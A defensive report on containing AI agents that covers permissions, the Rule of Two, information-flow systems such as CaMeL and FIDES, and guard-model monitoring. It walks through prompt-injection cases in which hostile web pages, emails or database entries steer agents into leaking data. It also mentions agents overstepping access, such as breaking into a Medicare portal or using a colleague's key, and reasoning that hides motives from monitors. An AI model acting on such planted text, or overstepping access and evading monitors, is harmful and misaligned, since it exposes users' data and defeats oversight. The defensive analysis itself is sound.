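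Separate credentials can limit what the agent may do after logging in. OpenAI recommends that companies give each task a token recording who requested the work and what it may involve. The agent's software exchanges the token for short-lived credentials, each valid for a particular resource and action. A coding agent might receive permission for an hour to read one repository and propose changes to it, but not to merge them. Anyone who steals the credential can then do little with it, and the company can use the logs to distinguish the agent's actions from the employee's.

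Within that hour the agent can still misuse whatever the credential allows. Ending the task may not prevent this, because a token that another service has already received can remain valid. Revoking the credential doesn't stop work already under way, so OpenAI advises companies to be able to both end the task and revoke the credential. Someone also has to define the permissions for each kind of task, and many services offer only broad ones. If the limits obstruct legitimate work too often, employees may switch to tools with less oversight.

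Google's approach for businesses is less strict. According to *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), an agent in Chrome Enterprise can't access or export data that its user isn't authorised to access or export. For example, it can't open payroll files if the employee can't. But most tasks need far less access than the employee has, so inheriting the employee's limits falls short of least privilege.

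### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a simpler test. Building on the lethal trifecta, it considers three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change state or communicate externally.

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" recommends that, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three abilities within a session: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. If a task requires all three and the agent can't start a new session with a fresh context, Meta says it should not operate autonomously and needs human approval or another reliable check.

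As with the trifecta, removing any one property blocks the attack. If ordinary software removes it, the attack fails however persuasive its text is. The table applies the rule to three tasks similar to Meta's examples.

| Task | Properties kept | How the developer removes the third | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research hotels on the open web | A and C | The browser has no logins or private files | The agent reveals details from the request or returns a false answer |
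| Fix bugs in a company's internal systems | B and C | A filter admits only material from trusted authors | The agent breaks a live system, or a trusted author passes on hostile text |
| Summarise and answer the day's mail | A and B | The agent writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | The person approves a draft without reading it |

Which property a developer can remove depends on the task. A coding agent that reviews a stranger's pull request has to read untrusted text, so filtering by author would defeat the purpose. The UT Austin slides suggest removing the secrets or the network connection instead. Read strictly, Meta's rule would still require supervision if the agent worked offline on private code, because editing files counts as changing state. The UT Austin slides would allow this work without supervision, since the user can undo the edits. Meta's rule is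 simpler partly because it doesn't distinguish edits that version control can reverse from irrecoverable payments.

Meta also allows an agent to change its properties during a session. For example, it might research on the internet without access to private data, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way, because hostile text from the research stage stays in the context. Even a one-way switch may not be enough. If the agent can still edit internal records, it could follow the hostile text and damage them. If it can save notes to long-term memory, a later session with internet access could leak those notes.

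Critics have objected that the rule makes some agents appear safer than they are. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram that labels every pair of properties "Safe" and only the combination of all three "Danger". An agent with properties A and C has no private data to leak, but a hostile page could still get it to post spam or attack other websites. Such an agent can also do harm without an attacker. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal had begun with web research, which would normally fall under A and C. Meta is more careful in its text, stating that the rule doesn't cover agent mistakes or excessive privileges and that it supplements least privilege.

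Evoke Security (2025), a security company, calls the rule a good starting point but not enough, and objects that human approval "shifts the burden to the user, which we know fails". The objection is strongest for email, where the main alternative to approval is to restrict senders or recipients, which makes the agent much less useful. It applies less to the hotel researcher, which nobody has to supervise. The rule is most useful for rejecting risky designs before release, but an agent that passes it may still be unsafe.

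### How Chrome limits its agent to certain websites

A browser agent often needs several websites but rarely all the ones its user is logged in to. According to *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), Google therefore designed Chrome to keep two sets of origins for each task. The agent may read pages from read-only origins, and it may also click and type on read-writable ones.

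Suppose a user asks the agent to find a recipe and order the ingredients. In the full design, the task would proceed like this:

1. The planning model proposes a recipe site and a grocery shop.
2. A separate gating function decides whether each is relevant. It doesn't see web content, so text on a page can't directly influence it.
3. Chrome makes the recipe site read-only and the shop read-writable. If the recipe page contains an advert from another origin, Chrome doesn't show the advert to the model.
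4. If a comment on the recipe tells the agent to open the user's mail, Chrome checks the mail site for relevance before going there, and should refuse.
5. If the model writes a web address itself, Chrome checks that it is a known public address, because an invented one could carry private data to an attacker.

The sets limit where data can go, but they can't stop a hostile recipe from influencing the order. The recipe might list an expensive, unneeded ingredient, which the agent could then buy from the permitted shop. Chrome therefore tries to get the user's confirmation before a purchase. It also asks before the agent visits sites on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks, and before it signs in with a saved password, which the model never sees directly.

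Parker acknowledges that the first version tracked only the read-writable set. This may explain why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found in early 2026 that Gemini in Chrome could read framed pages from other sites. The full design would hide those pages if they were irrelevant. In August, Berschadski again described limiting the agent to sites relevant to the task, but didn't mention separate sets for reading and writing. The design affects a growing number of people. Google launched the agent, called auto browse, in January, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). In December it extended the feature to subscribers on a cheaper plan in the US and India, according to McNeal's *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* (2026).

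Hiding irrelevant frames from an agent would prevent a kind of data leak that has occurred in testing. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested BrowserOS, an open-source browser agent, on pages that displayed private data from another site in a frame. When the user asked the agent to write a summary of the page in a text box, it copied the private data into the box every time, even though no attacker was involved. When the agent instead visited the two sites one after the other, the team saw such leaks only if someone had planted instructions.

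Wang, Chen and colleagues found that planted instructions often caused agents to carry data from one site they visited to another. ChatGPT Atlas leaked the targeted private data in 99 of 150 runs. Limiting an agent to relevant websites doesn't prevent this if both sites are relevant. The researchers built SOPGuard, which asks the user before data from one site enters another. It eliminated the leaks in their tests and increased running time by about 2% to 6%.

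Setting permissions for whole websites is also imperfect. *SPIDES* (2026) describes an attack in which a direct message on a social network tells the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. Because the data stays on one site, a rule about moving data between sites doesn't apply. Such a rule can also trigger an approval request for a harmless transfer between two sites.

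### Limits in other browser and coding agents

Agent products restrict different things. Gemini Spark, Google's assistant, can use saved credentials and the accounts a person is signed in to in Chrome. Sood (2026) writes in *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome* that it needs the user's permission to do this and further approval for sensitive actions. Such an assistant can do more than one with an empty browser profile, but relies more on the user making good decisions. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that the agents in Brave, Edge and Firefox had stronger separation between websites but could do much less. Codex's default sandbox restricts files and network connections, but not which buttons an agent may press on a web page.

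Google is also working on limits for agents that control Chrome from outside. Many of these agents use automation protocols designed for software testing, which give a program almost complete control of the browser. Europa Press' *Google propone un sistema de permisos en Chrome* (2026) reports an early proposal for restricted sessions. An agent would start with only default permissions and have to request the sites it may visit, the commands it may send and the events it may receive. The user could pause the session or withdraw permissions at any time. But if the agent has permission to click on a page, the system can't distinguish an ordinary button from one that deletes data.

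*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes that websites publish a file of rules for agents. An airline could let agents check seats but forbid them to pay without human approval. Because a site's owner knows what each button does, the file could supply detail that a browser lacks. Unless the site or browser enforces the rules, though, they work only if the agent reads and follows them.

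### Splitting one assistant into three

A developer could try to keep browser, code and account tools all available by giving each to a different agent. Suppose a user wants to compare hotels for a team trip, calculate the cost and email the result to a colleague. One agent would research hotels on the web with no access to private data, another would run code to calculate the cost with no network connection, and a third would send the email but be unable to open web pages.

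| Agent | What it could leak on its own | What it could damage on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Web researcher | The details in its request, such as the city and dates | Other people's websites, through forms and posts |
| Coder | Nothing directly to the outside | The files in its sandbox and the calculation |
| Mail agent | The entire mailbox | Stored messages, and the user's relationships with anyone it writes to |

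Splitting the work among agents makes the researcher and the coder safer. A hostile hotel page can't make the researcher open the user's mail, and a malicious program in the coder's sandbox can't upload anything. The mail agent is still dangerous because strangers can send it text by email. It has all three properties in Meta's rule, so it needs a list of approved recipients or human review even before the agents start working together.

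When these agents pass work to one another, they reconnect what the developer separated. Suppose a hotel's page says that group bookings require the organiser's recent travel confirmations, sent to a given email address. The researcher includes this in its summary as a booking condition. The coder copies it into the notes beside the total cost. The mail agent reads the notes, finds the confirmations in the mailbox and sends them to the address. The attacker's text has reached an agent with access to private data, even though that agent never opened a web page and the researcher never saw the mailbox.

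Private data can also pass from the mail agent to the researcher. If the mail agent asks the researcher to check a reservation, the question may contain a name and booking code, and the researcher may type both into a malicious site. The coder's isolation can also fail when its work leaves the sandbox. It might build a spreadsheet that contains a harmful script the researcher copied from a web page. The script can do little in the sandbox, but it may run with the user's permissions when the user opens the file.

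The researcher and the coder can each pass Meta's Rule of Two in their own sessions while the team as a whole has all three properties. Jing and colleagues place this problem at the boundary between agents, where one agent should treat another's message as a limited contribution rather than an instruction. They cite *Prompt Infection*, an earlier study in which a compromised agent passed malicious instructions to others. They also find that research on isolating agents from each other is less systematic than research on hostile web pages, and call for tests of whether the record of where text came from is kept when the text is summarised.

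The developer can reduce the risk of one agent misleading another by restricting what they pass between them. The research agent might return only a hotel's name from an approved list, a price as a number and two dates, so it could not pass on a request for travel confirmations. The user could choose the email's recipient before the research begins, and the mail tool could block any other. A false price would still get through, and the research agent could not report useful details that have no field, such as free cancellation.

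## Containment by tracking data and checking sequences of actions

In the team of three agents, the mail agent sent the travel confirmations to a stranger because nothing in its notes showed that the request came from a hotel's web page. Information-flow control keeps a record of where data came from. Software outside the model labels each piece of data, keeps the labels attached as the agent copies and combines the data, and checks them before any tool call that could do harm.

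Most designs use two labels. An integrity label shows whether the data comes from a trusted source, and a confidentiality label lists the people who may read it. Anything the agent makes from inputs $x$ and $y$ inherits the strictest label of each kind, written

$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y$$

A summary of a trusted file and an untrusted web page is untrusted. If Ana, Bob and Carol may read meeting minutes, but only Ana and Carol may read a salary list, then only Ana and Carol may read a summary of both.

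*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes two rules that use these labels. A consequential call, such as a payment, may run only if no untrusted data influenced it. A call that sends data may run only if every recipient is allowed to read that data. In a follow-up, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a call that sends data needs to satisfy only one of the two rules.

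### Sending the minutes to Bob

Suppose Ana asks an agent to "send the minutes in this shared document to Bob". Ana, Bob and Carol may read the document. Carol has pasted part of a supplier's email into it, so the harness labels it untrusted. With a clean document, the task runs like this:

1. Ana's request enters the context with a trusted label.
2. The agent opens the document. The context now contains untrusted text that only Ana, Bob and Carol may read, and everything the model writes from here on inherits those labels.
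3. The model issues a call to email the minutes to Bob. Untrusted text could have influenced this call, so it fails the rule for consequential actions. But Bob may read the document, so the call passes the rule on recipients, and the harness sends the email.

Now suppose the pasted text includes an instruction to send the minutes to an address at the supplier as well, and the model adds that address. The supplier isn't among the document's permitted readers, so the call fails both rules and the harness blocks it. The harness doesn't have to recognise the instruction as an attack, so clever wording doesn't help the attacker.

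If the line had named Carol instead, the harness would have sent the email, because Carol is allowed to read the minutes. The rule limits what an attacker can achieve but doesn't prevent the manipulation. It can also block actions the user wants. If Ana had asked the agent to send the minutes to the supplier, the harness would have blocked the email, because the model had already read untrusted text when it wrote the call and the harness can't determine whether the address came from Ana or from the document.

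### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, avoids this problem by setting the plan before the agent reads anything. It extends Willison's "dual LLM" pattern, in which a privileged model can use tools but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*).

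In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted version of Python. For Ana's request, the program might be:

```
doc = open_document("Team meeting")
minutes = ask_quarantined_model("Extract the minutes", doc)
bob = find_contact("Bob")
send_email(to=bob, body=minutes)
```

The task then runs as follows:

1. The privileged model writes the program from Ana's request and the descriptions of the tools. It sees nothing else.
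2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, opens the document and stores the text with its labels. The privileged model never sees this text.
3. The quarantined model extracts the minutes, which inherit the document's labels.
4. The interpreter finds Bob's address in Ana's contacts, which it trusts.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the policy for that tool. Bob is a trusted recipient, so the email goes out.

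If the document names the supplier, only the quarantined model reads that line. It might copy the line into the minutes, but it can't send an email, and the program has no step that writes to the supplier.

The policy check matters when the user relies on the document for a detail. Suppose Ana says that Bob's address is in the document. The quarantined model then has to extract the address, and hostile text could make it return the attacker's address instead. An agent using the original dual LLM pattern would then send the minutes to the attacker. CaMeL's interpreter records that the address came from the document, so it can refuse the call or ask Ana.

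The main test of such systems is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts, and attacks planted in the data. The CaMeL team wrote that its approach "effectively solves" the benchmark. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL. It also reports that, without attacks, CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, while the competing system completed 59.

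That rerun may be unfair to CaMeL because it used an adapted version of the code. Kolluri and colleagues say such defences lower task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. An unprotected agent built on GPT-4o completes about four in five tasks, so it would still complete about half after a drop of that size.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026) gave a coordinating agent, a database agent and a notification agent each its own CaMeL. They asked the agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details on Slack. They also planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address. The coordinator put the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent's privileged model treated the request as if it came from a user and added an email to the attacker to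 its plan.

The researchers propose fixing this by passing instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, so that the receiving planner never sees the data. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and never with the two channels. Despite the 0.2% rate, the successful attack on the notification agent shows that giving each agent a separate CaMeL can still fail when an attacker targets the handover.

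### CaMeL for computer use

An agent that works through a screen has to look at it to know where to click, but the screen may show a hostile page. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, kept the planner from seeing the screen by having it write branches in advance for the situations it expected. A quarantined model describes the screen, and a further check determines, for example, whether a cookie banner is visible. The result selects one of the planner's branches, so a hostile page can influence which branch runs but can't add a step.

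Computer-use plans are long, with an average of 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches for CaMeL plans on AgentDojo. About half of each computer-use plan consists of fallbacks that a given run never needs.

Foerster and colleagues tested the system on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in desktop applications, and report that it keeps up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. That figure is based on 109 tasks, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears, from the paper's totals, to have solved without protection. The protected agent solved 62 of them (57%) in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 (28%) in a single attempt.

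They also report that protection raised the score of UI-TARS, a small open model, from 24.4% to 29.0%. But the protected version had three attempts per task, and the unprotected version apparently had one. With one attempt, the protected version would have scored about 22%. Repeated attempts are also less useful on real accounts, where a failed attempt may already have sent an email or deleted a file.

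### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, plans one step at a time. The planner sees trusted results directly, but the harness replaces each untrusted value with the name of a variable. The planner can pass the variable to a tool, or have a quarantined model answer questions about it, without seeing the contents itself. It can also open the variable, but this makes the planner's context untrusted, which restricts its later tool calls.

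Suppose Ana asks the agent to check her latest emails and add any meeting request to her calendar. The planner uses the quarantined model to check for a request, and restricts its output to "yes" or "no". Such an answer is very unlikely to carry an injected instruction, so a policy can let the planner act on it. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants, and the planner passes them to the calendar without reading them. CaMeL can only choose among branches written in advance, whereas FIDES can revise its plan after each answer.

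This flexibility can require many more tokens. In the computer-use tests, FIDES performed about as well as CaMeL, but FIDES increased token use roughly thirtyfold, compared with about twofold for CaMeL. The increase was larger because FIDES sent the planner the full history at every step.

The table shows results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Costa and colleagues measured the completion rates without attacks.

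| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted data in variables lets FIDES complete more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same checks, except on travel tasks. Most travel tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context, so the checks rarely interfered there, and GPT-4o often misused the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

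The zeros depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so the labels relied on knowing in advance where attacks could appear. Nobody knows this for a real mailbox. A company could label every email as untrusted, but then its agents would complete fewer tasks.

Completion rates alone also somewhat understate the benefit of FIDES, because many real agents have to ask their users before each consequential step. Kolluri and colleagues measured how many AgentDojo tasks agents using o3-mini could complete without asking the user. An ordinary agent completed 24.3% and FIDES completed 50.1%. Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner uses the policies to try to avoid violations, completed 59.1%.

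FIDES tracks the data an agent copies, but not what its choices reveal. If an agent emails Bob only when a private file mentions an illness, Bob may learn of the illness from the email's arrival, even if the email doesn't mention it. Noninterference, a strict secrecy property from research on military systems, would forbid this. Costa and colleagues rejected it because it would in effect prevent an agent from doing anything publicly visible after reading a secret.

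### Checking a whole chain of tools

*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) describes the Dynamic Security Control Compositor (DSCC), which checks a combination of tools before the agent starts and individual calls while it runs. DSCC uses a policy that someone has written for each tool, while SkillReact's install-time checker, which also looks at combinations, infers what each skill can do from words and code.

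Each tool's policy states the most sensitive data the tool handles, whether that data must stay inside the organisation, whether the tool sends anything out, which networks it may run on, and how long a session may last. DSCC combines the policies by taking the highest sensitivity, the shortest session and only the networks that every tool may use, so adding a tool can tighten the combined policy but never loosen it.

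DSCC checks the whole set of tools together because some conflicts, like the lethal trifecta, involve three tools at once. For example, one tool might be allowed on networks A and B, a second on B and C, and a third on A and C. Any two of these tools share a network, but no network is allowed for all three.

DSCC also tracks the most sensitive data the agent has opened so far. In one of the researchers' examples, an agent reads public documents and then salary records that must not leave the company. When it later tries to upload a file to the cloud, DSCC blocks the upload and ends the session.

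Schneider and colleagues tested every pair and triple of 16 policies, which covered 32 tools. By default, DSCC blocked 79.2% of pairs and 95.5% of triples. It blocked 42.5% of pairs and 60.5% of triples under a looser setting that lets tools handle data above their own sensitivity level as long as nothing sensitive leaves the organisation. These rates depend on how the researchers assigned sensitivity levels to the tools and don't measure how many attacks DSCC would stop. The researchers also didn't test how many tasks an agent could complete.

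The catalogue suggests that a general-purpose agent would complete few tasks under DSCC. The email policy is incompatible with every other policy under both settings, so DSCC would not start Ana's task, even though Bob is allowed to read the minutes. It would also block any session in which an agent could both read company files and fetch web pages.

Schneider and colleagues argue that a company can correct a policy that blocks too much, but can't undo a leak. They suggest splitting long tasks into shorter chains that DSCC approves separately. But this wouldn't help Ana. If the minutes kept their label when they passed to the chain that sends email, DSCC would block that chain. If they lost their label, splitting the task would bypass the check.

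DSCC also doesn't label whether data comes from a trusted source. An instruction planted in one company file could still lead an agent to overwrite other files, because no data would leave the organisation.

### Exact rules suit single-domain agents

CaMeL, FIDES and DSCC all rely on rules that ordinary software can check. Hong and colleagues, who studied how widely such checks apply, call them symbolic guardrails. For example, before an airline's agent cancels a ticket, a few lines of code can check that the ticket belongs to the customer and that the flight hasn't left.

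The team reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety, looking for rules precise enough to check and general enough to cover all of an agent's tasks. Five of the 25 benchmarks for domain-specific agents had such rules, and none of the 55 for general-purpose agents did. One general-purpose benchmark had precise rules, but each applied to a single task. These counts cover only rules that researchers have already written, so they don't show whether such rules are possible for general-purpose agents.

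Exact rules are easier to write for a tool with one function than for a terminal, because they need an action with a fixed meaning and a condition that software can look up. A tool for cancelling tickets always cancels a ticket, and the airline's database records whether the flight has left. A terminal accepts any command, and deleting a folder may be what one user wants but a disaster for another. A rule against deleting important files leaves the model to judge which files are important. A ban on all deletion would avoid that problem, but it would also stop the agent from tidying a disk.

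A general-purpose agent can still use tools that have exact rules. If it cancels a flight through the airline's tool, the airline's checks apply. But it is hard to write enough rules to cover everything else the agent might do. Information-flow rules help because they don't depend on what the data is about. A rule that data may go only to people allowed to read it works equally well for meeting minutes, source code and medical records.

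Exact rules work well where they exist. Hong and colleagues found that software could enforce 93 of the 126 rules for an airline agent, an in-car assistant and a medical records agent. Only five of those 93 needed complex methods such as information-flow control. When the agents had the rules only in their instructions, they broke enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the model and the test. Enforcing the rules in software made those violations impossible and didn't reduce task completion. The in-car assistant's task completion rose from 59% to 72%, perhaps because a blocked call returned an explanation that helped the agent find an acceptable alternative.

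### When the next step depends on what a page says

The installation task from the beginning would be difficult for CaMeL and FIDES. The command came from a guide on a stranger's web page, and an error message determined the next step. A CaMeL planner could pass the command to the terminal without reading it, but a policy against running untrusted commands would block it. FIDES could read the guide, but its context would then be untrusted, so the same policy would block the terminal. In either case, the user would have to approve the command or trust the guide. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists this among the open problems of information-flow control, because agents sometimes have good reason to follow outside documentation.

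In AgentDojo, the right sequence of tool calls depends on the data in 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks, but in more than 40% of banking and Slack tasks. In many of the banking tasks, the agent has to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also what an attacker wants it to do.

Prudentia can ask the user to vouch for untrusted text before the planner opens it. If an email contains a ten-item to-do list, the user can approve the email once instead of approving each action. However, any hostile line the user overlooks then counts as trusted. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes another approach, in which a sub-agent may call tools after reading untrusted text, but only those that the text's labels permit.

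Tasks that don't depend on untrusted text are much easier to protect. Kolluri and colleagues tested Prudentia on imitations of Reddit and GitLab, hiding what people had written and leaving the sites' own buttons visible. No attack succeeded, and the agent never needed approval. But the agent only had to post a comment or upvote a post, which it could do without reading anything a stranger had written.

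### Labels that spread

Suppose Ana's agent opens the salary list to answer a question and then writes an email to Bob about lunch. Bob isn't allowed to read the list, so a strict harness would block the email even if it contained nothing from the list. Researchers call this label creep. *GIF* (2026) explains that any token in a language model's context may slightly affect any later one, so to be certain, a harness has to assume that every token influenced all later ones.

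Hiding data in variables reduces the problem, and so does dividing the work among agents. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated teams of agents on thousands of random tasks. Sensitive labels spread less when agents could communicate directly, when teams were larger, and when only a few agents handled the sensitive calls. When four of 20 calls were sensitive, passing everything through a coordinator caused about five more calls per hundred to be labelled sensitive than direct communication did.

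Larger teams can also need many more links, and someone has to monitor each one. Even the best arrangement didn't stop labels from spreading. The simulation didn't use a language model, and it counted calls with sensitive labels rather than failed tasks, so it doesn't show how much work a real team would lose.

Another approach is to estimate which inputs affected a call and drop the labels of the rest. *Sightline* (2026) removed half of the unnecessary labels on one test agent this way, with misses in 3.9% of episodes. It kept the labels on almost all the attacks in the test. However, this approach replaces a guarantee with an estimate that will sometimes be wrong.

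### What the labels miss

Hostile text can do harm without changing the plan. The document in Ana's task might falsely state that the meeting approved a payment. The quarantined model would copy this into the minutes, the interpreter would send them to Bob as planned, and Bob might pay. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary. They also treat the agent's replies to its user as harmless, so a fraudster's phone number would reach the user unchecked. A stricter policy could block the agent from sending anything untrusted, but then the agent couldn't forward an ordinary document on its own.

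False content can also influence which branch of a plan an agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They put a fake cookie banner inside an advert, and when the agent tried to deal with the banner as planned, it clicked through to the attacker's site. Neither comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code nor asking other models for a second opinion reliably stopped such attacks. Policies are hard to apply to clicks because a click is only a pair of coordinates, which don't show what it will do.

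Labels also help little when an agent oversteps without being attacked. If the harness treats a company's files as trusted, the agent that used a colleague's key to get spending figures would satisfy the rule for consequential actions. The rule depends on whose text influenced the decision, not whether the manager would have accepted it. Kolluri and colleagues say that information-flow control can replace human approval as a defence against attacks, but not as a check on the model's mistakes.

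### Who writes the policies

Someone has to decide which sources to trust, who may read each file and what each tool may do. Some of these decisions can be automated. For example, Costa and colleagues treated an email's senders and recipients as its permitted readers, but that list can be wrong if someone has since shared the email more widely.

Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is "deeply nervous" about anything that makes ordinary users think about security policies. He hopes for good default settings and a clear interface. Companies can have specialists write the policies, but every new or changed tool adds to their work. Schneider and colleagues suggest that developers write the policies for their own tools, because they know best what the tools do, while a central team sets minimum requirements. The researchers also want the central team to audit these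 policies, because developers have an incentive to make them permissive so that nothing blocks their tools.

A policy must also be accurate. In Schneider and colleagues' catalogue, the policy for the terminal lists it as sending nothing outside the organisation, which is true only if a sandbox cuts off the terminal's network connection.

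## Monitoring, human approval and stopping an agent

The agent that used a colleague's key to fetch the spending figures could have passed an information-flow check, but a monitor might have caught it. A monitor is a program or person that watches an agent's work and judges whether it is acceptable, so it can flag a step that no rule forbids. Monitors sometimes judge wrongly, and a correct alarm prevents harm only if something stops the agent in time.

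### What a monitor can see

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to fix the shop's order form and then send the project to a contractor. To test the form, the agent uses the terminal to copy the shop's customer records into the project folder as `test-data.csv`. Once the form works, the agent compresses the folder and emails it to the contractor, who now has every customer's name and address.

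| Evidence | What it shows here | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and their arguments | The agent copied a file, compressed a folder and sent an attachment | What the files contain |
| Results | The copied file has a column of home addresses | Whether the contractor may see them |
| Stated reasoning | The agent planned to test the form with realistic data | Anything the agent didn't write down |
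| Changes in the environment | A large attachment left the mailbox | Why it left, and often any chance to prevent it |

Developers commonly use one AI model to monitor another's actions and reasoning, according to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI warns that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening in the models it tests before release. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that a model's reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect its motives. A monitor that reads only the reasoning could therefore miss a harmful action that is obvious from the agent's tool calls.

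### One call, one trajectory, or many sessions

A monitor that judges each call separately would probably approve everything the shop's agent did, because developers routinely copy files and the owner asked for the email. The harm comes from combining a step in the software development domain with a later one in the accounts domain.

A monitor that judges the trajectory can detect that connection because its input includes both the call that copied the customer records and the call that sent the folder. Checking only the agent's final answer would not be enough, because "I fixed the form and sent the project" is true and sounds harmless. *TRACE* (2026) describes risk in an intermediate step, such as a hidden transfer of data, as the dominant way in which agents with tools fail. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Yang and colleagues) criticizes most safety benchmarks for scoring only the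 final output or the final state.

Now suppose the owner asks for the repair on Monday and the email on Thursday, in separate sessions. Thursday's trajectory contains only a request to send a project folder and the tool call that sends it. The monitor can't identify `test-data.csv` as customer data without Monday's record too. Monitoring across sessions can catch such cases, but it requires storing a detailed history of the user's work, which would be valuable to an attacker.

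The record may also be split between companies. The agent's maker might hold the log of terminal calls, while the mail provider's log shows only that the owner's account sent an attachment at a certain time. The two logs probably use different identifiers for the same task. An investigator could match them by time, but this is unreliable when the agent runs several tasks at once. One log may leave out file names, and neither company can simply hand over a customer's records to the other. The task token that OpenAI recommends for credentials could serve as a shared identifier if every service recorded it.

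### How well guard models judge multi-step work

A guard model assesses another model's inputs or actions. *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 of them on more than 1,000 records of agents calling tools. Thirteen were general-purpose language models asked to act as guards, and seven were specialised safety models. The records covered 12 kinds of risk, including prompt injection, privacy leaks, invented information and mismatched tool interfaces.

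The general-purpose models consistently did better than the specialised ones. A guard's performance correlated strongly with its scores on tests of handling structured data (0.79) and hardly at all with its resistance to jailbreaks. Tool calls usually come in JSON, a format of nested labels and values, so a guard may miss a harmful call because it matches values to the wrong labels. A guard's record of catching offensive chat messages may therefore be a poor basis for choosing one to monitor tool calls.

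Chen and colleagues also found that accuracy held up on longer trajectories and improved in later steps, when the guard could judge what the agent had done instead of what its tools might do. This is encouraging because the Claude models in OS-BLIND rarely reconsidered a task after accepting it, and a separate guard might still catch harms that develop halfway through.

*ToolSafe* (2026) scores guards that judge individual steps in a trajectory. The table compares GPT-4o with TS-Guard, the paper's own guard model, with borderline calls counted as safe. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published accuracy, recall and F1 scores. Recall is the share of harmful calls that the guard catches, and F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct.

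| Test | GPT-4o: harmful calls caught | GPT-4o: harmless calls flagged | TS-Guard: harmful calls caught | TS-Guard: harmless calls flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 63% | 14% | 78% | 40% |
| ASB | 44% | 7% | 78% | 6% |
| AgentDojo | 99% | 21% | 53% | 1% |

Neither model is reliably better. On AgentDojo, GPT-4o caught nearly all the harmful calls but flagged a fifth of the harmless ones, while TS-Guard raised few false alarms but missed almost half of the harmful calls. A current model would probably do better than GPT-4o, which is old, but scores vary so much between tests that a guard's score on one kind of work may not hold for another.

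Harms built from several steps can be even harder to detect. In *SciTrace* (2026), a study of agents for scientific research, a check on the whole trajectory detected 63 of 80 harmful combinations of steps. It caught 15 of 18 in biology but only 9 of 14 in information science.

### A thousand false alarms a day

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, a better combination than either guard achieved in the table. On an average day it raises

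$$10 \times 0.95 = 9.5 \text{ real alarms} \quad \text{and} \quad 99{,}990 \times 0.01 \approx 1{,}000 \text{ false ones}$$

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If a person needs five minutes to check each one, checking them all takes 84 hours of work a day. Improving detection hardly changes this, since a monitor that caught all 10 harmful actions would still raise the same 1,000 false alarms. The false-alarm rate matters far more because harmless actions are much more common than harmful ones.

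Many companies can't afford ten reviewers, so they review in stages. Suppose a slower, more careful model examines only the flagged actions, confirming 90% of the real alarms and dismissing 95% of the false ones.

| | First monitor | After the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms | 9.5 | 8.6 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 50 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.9% | 15% |
| Human checking time, at five minutes each | 84 hours | 5 hours |

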